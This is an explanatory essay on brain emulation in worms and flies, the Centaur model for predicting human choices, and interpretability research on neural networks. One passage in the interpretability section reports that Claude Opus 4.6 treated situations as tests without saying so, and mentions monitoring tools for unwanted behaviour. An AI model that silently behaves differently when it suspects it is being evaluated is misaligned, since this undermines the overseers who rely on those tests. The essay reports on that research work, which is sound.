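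Someone could copy a brain without fully understanding it, but they would still have to know which details affect how it behaves. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that details below some level make no important difference, but they did not know which level. They estimated that simulating a human brain as a network of firing cells would take about 10¹⁸ calculations per second. Including the chemistry inside the cells would take about 10²⁵, or ten million times as many. The fastest supercomputers passed the lower figure in 2022.

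*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* divides brain emulation into scanning and "functionalization", which means working out what the scanned parts do. Research on the worm *C. elegans* shows that functionalization can be harder than scanning.

### The worm

The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. In 1986, John White and colleagues published a wiring diagram of its entire nervous system, after years of tracing cells by hand through electron microscope images. Decades later, nobody could use the diagram to simulate the worm's full range of behaviour.

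The worm's wiring diagram shows which neurons touch, but not how strong the connections are, and it doesn't always show whether one neuron excites or inhibits another. Most of the worm's neurons also don't fire in the all-or-nothing way that simple models assume. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues reported stimulating neurons one at a time and measuring how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The responses often differed from what the wiring would suggest, partly because neurons release chemicals that drift to neurons they aren't directly connected to. A wiring diagram leaves these signals out.

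Researchers have since simulated some of the worm's behaviour. In 2024 a team in Beijing published a model of 136 of its neurons joined to a simulated body, which wriggled towards food. To make the model work, the team adjusted the connection strengths, which the scan could not supply, until the activity of pairs of simulated neurons rose and fell together much as it does in living worms. The model's success therefore does not show that copying the wiring is enough.

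### The fly

The adult fruit fly has far more neurons, but its wiring has been more informative. In 2024 a large collaboration published a connectome, or complete wiring map, of the 139,255 neurons in a female fly's brain. According to *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026), computers traced the cells in images of the brain, and people then spent 33 person-years correcting the results.

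Philip Shiu and colleagues turned this map into a simulation by making almost everything else as simple as possible. Each model neuron adds up the signals it receives, gradually leaks away what it has gathered, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. All the neurons have the same threshold and the same rate of leaking. The effect that the other neurons have on neuron *i* at a given moment is

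> input to *i* = *w* × (*A*ᵢ₁*s*₁ + *A*ᵢ₂*s*₂ + *A*ᵢ₃*s*₃ + …)

Here *s*ⱼ is 1 if neuron *j* has just fired and 0 if it hasn't. *A*ᵢⱼ is the number of connections from *j* to *i*, with a minus sign if *j* quiets other neurons. Suppose two neurons have just fired, one with 30 connections that excite *i* and another with 10 that quiet it. The input to *i* is then 30*w* − 10*w* = 20*w*. Every *A*ᵢⱼ comes from the map, so Shiu and colleagues had to adjust only *w*, which is the same for the whole brain.

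When researchers activated the neurons that detect sugar in a simulated fly brain, the activity spread to a neuron that makes a fly extend its proboscis to feed. Activating neurons that detect bitterness reduced this response. The model also predicted which of the neurons in between were important. The researchers tested many of these predictions in living flies, by switching neurons on with light or silencing them, and most were correct. The model also predicted part of the circuit that a fly uses to clean its antennae.

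Shiu and colleagues predicted what individual neurons would do and then checked, as Arjun Bharioke had asked neuroscientists to do for a circuit. They could also explain in general terms how the taste of sugar leads to feeding. But their model leaves out most of the fly, including hunger, learning and the chemicals that drift between neurons. Many real neurons fire all the time, but the model's neurons are silent until something excites them, so it can't show what happens when a signal works by quieting neurons. It succeeded with short, fixed reactions, where these omissions probably matter least. Mineault adds that wiring is unusually informative in flies, because their brains are very similar to one another and depend less on learning than the mammalian cortex does.

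### The state of emulation in 2026

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a simulated fly brain controlling a simulated body that walked and groomed itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) points out that the brain could not form memories because the simulation had no rules for changing its connections.

In September researchers released a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, which Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced for Google. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) puts it at about 166,700 neurons. Unlike the earlier map, it includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so people can connect the simulated brain to muscles. Within days, amateurs had posted videos of fly brains playing video games. Mineault examined how they worked and found that most did not show the wiring turning sensations into suitable movements.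 The maker of one demonstration, in which a fly slices blocks in time to music, said it worked on only one piece and made little use of what the fly saw. In others, programmers had trained a flexible program on top of the map, and that program could have learned the task almost regardless of the fly's wiring.

许 (2026) reports in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* that a team at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia presented more careful work that November. They connected the nerve cord's neurons to a simulated body with 96 leg muscles and thousands of sensory bristles. When they prompted the simulated fly to walk left or right, neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord became active in patterns like those in living flies. Activating the same simulated neurons while the fly walked forward made it turn. Some of the researchers had earlier modelled the fly's visual system. They guessed that its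 wiring served to detect motion and trained the network to do that, which helped to supply numbers missing from the wiring map. The activity of the network's neurons matched recordings from real flies.

Modelling a human brain is a far larger task. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain* puts the number of neurons at about 86 billion and describes a complete map of their connections as far beyond present technology and budgets. Costs have fallen quickly, though. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* estimates that mapping cost about $16,000 per neuron in 1986 and could approach $1 by 2030, at which price a human map would cost about $86 billion. The same summary identifies the main barrier to better emulations as a shortage of good experimental data, not hardware or algorithms.

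More scanning alone will not remove that barrier. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* explains that researchers' ability to map connections is growing much faster than their ability to record what the connected neurons do. It calls for emulations to pass tests of neural activity, behaviour in a body, and responses to deliberate interference. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says that scientists now expect human brain emulation to happen eventually, probably in a few decades. The successes so far are with animals that have fewer than a million neurons, so any date for a human emulation is a guess about how well the methods will scale.

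### Predicting choices without a theory

Some researchers model behaviour directly, without modelling the brain. In 2025 Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues published Centaur, a system meant to predict what people will do in almost any psychology experiment that can be described in words. They collected 160 experiments on gambling, memory, learning and many other subjects, and wrote each one out in plain English. More than 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices in these experiments.

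They started with Llama 3.1, a language model that Meta had already trained on a vast amount of text. They kept its 70 billion numbers fixed and added new ones, equal to about 0.15% of the total, which they adjusted so that the model assigned higher probability to the choices people actually made. This took about five days on a single processor.

To test Centaur, Binz and colleagues held back the data from a tenth of the participants and measured the probability Centaur gave to each choice those participants made. They scored each prediction by −log *p*, where *p* is that probability, so lower scores are better. Centaur averaged 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of 64%. The original Llama averaged 0.58, or 56%. Psychologists' models, each designed for one kind of task, averaged 0.56, or 57%. Centaur did better than the psychologists' models in almost every experiment.

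A system can predict new people well by learning the quirks of familiar experiments, so Binz and colleagues also changed the experiments. They replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, gave people three options where the training data had two, and added a kind of logical reasoning problem absent from the training data. Centaur still predicted people better than Llama did. In one game it predicted 64% of human players' choices but only 35% of artificial players' choices, so it had learned something specific to people. Its internal activity also became more useful for predicting human brain scans, though its training data included none.

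### Objections to Centaur

Critics compare such systems to tide tables, which predict high water but do not explain tides. Moore's boxes strengthen the comparison. Even if Centaur predicted every choice perfectly, it could do so by a process quite different from the one people use to choose.

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could repeat a list of 256 digits, when most people manage about seven. A model with human short-term memory would have failed. Wei Liu and Nai Ding changed the instructions in some experiments to tell Centaur simply to choose option A, but it often gave the answers that people had given to the original question. It may therefore have relied on patterns in the examples and made little use of the instructions.

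Another objection is that a model can predict a person's next choice without being able to behave like a person. In the main tests, Centaur was given all of a person's earlier choices before predicting the next one. Suppose a woman presses the left key ten times, then the right key ten times, and so on. A program that always predicts a repeat of her last choice will be right nine times in ten, but if it plays the game alone, it will press the same key for ever. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur behaved much like people when it played some tasks alone. Sabrina Namazova and colleagues also had it play alone, and found that its behaviour differed systematically from people's.

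Binz and colleagues had used Centaur to find an explanation, which gave them an answer to the charge that it explains nothing. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from experts, some more reliable than others. An AI system given the data proposed that people pick the product with more good ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. This rule predicted choices less well than Centaur did, so the researchers looked at the choices that Centaur got right and the rule got wrong. In many of them, people had followed the most reliable expert even though the other product had more good ratings. A revised rule that gave some weight to both considerations predicted choices about as well as Centaur and was simple enough to state in a sentence.

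Centaur achieves the fourth meaning of understanding, prediction in detail, for choices in experiments like those it learned from. It doesn't provide a general explanation, but psychologists can use it to see how much behaviour their own explanation has missed. It also casts doubt on the premise that modelling requires understanding, since its makers didn't need a theory of choice to predict choices better than specialists who had one. However, they did need a language model trained on text full of people's own observations about what people do.

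### Networks with nothing hidden

Centaur is also a system that people can inspect completely and still find hard to explain. Neel Nanda, who studies neural networks at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that researchers know exactly what a network does mathematically but not what it means. He compared this to knowing every connection in a human brain and the activity of every neuron. Researchers can stop a network at any step, change one number, and run it again from the same starting point. Although anyone can inspect any step, the calculation is epistemically opaque because nobody could follow billions of them.

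A team at the AI company Anthropic long aimed at a full account of how the company's models work, by dividing them into understandable components and describing how the components interact. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that, over the year to December 2026, the team shifted towards work that could make AI safer within about 18 months. It did so partly because a complete account had proved difficult, and partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes tools for reading their internal activity more urgent. A team at Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* as a move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering".

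Partial accounts have been easier to obtain. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains one copy of a language model to describe the model's internal activity in words, and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. If the reconstruction resembles the original activity, the description must have carried a good deal of information about it. The method revealed cases in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 treated a situation as a test without mentioning it. But the training rewarded only accurate reconstruction, so a description could help the second copy and still mislead a human reader.

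These descriptions mostly cover what a network is representing, not the calculations that produced it. In human terms, they are closer to mental content than to mental process. They provide understanding in the second sense, monitoring. Anthropic already uses such tools to watch for unwanted behaviour, although Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

Some researchers think a fuller account is closer than this suggests. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata disputes the common belief that networks short of space store unrelated ideas in the same neuron, which would make individual neurons unreadable. He and his colleagues had found almost no understandable neurons in the last layer of an early image-recognition network. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, he could easily interpret at least 99% of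 that layer's neurons. In a language model with 32 billion adjustable numbers, he estimates that about 90% of the roles he examined had one main job and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. He calls these figures preliminary and his conclusion a working hypothesis.

Plausible descriptions of neurons need careful checking. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis tested thousands of spots, so some passed by chance. At the usual 5% threshold, 10,000 tests of pure noise produce about 500 false discoveries. Méloux and colleagues report that several popular methods for interpreting AI also give believable explanations of neural networks with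 random weights, which have learned nothing. Researchers can guard against this by applying each method to a random network as well and checking whether the explanations look any worse.

A correct description of every neuron would not explain how neurons work together, just as someone might know the job of each transistor in a chip and still not know how the chip runs Donkey Kong. Cammarata recognises this and also studies the circuits that neurons form. If he is right, a general explanation of large artificial networks may be within reach, although these networks are much easier to study than brains because nobody has to slice them up to read them. Researchers struggle to explain them even though they are not studying their own minds, so self-reference can't be what makes the work hard. Like human brains, these networks have many parts that combine in many ways, which is enough to make them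 hard to explain.
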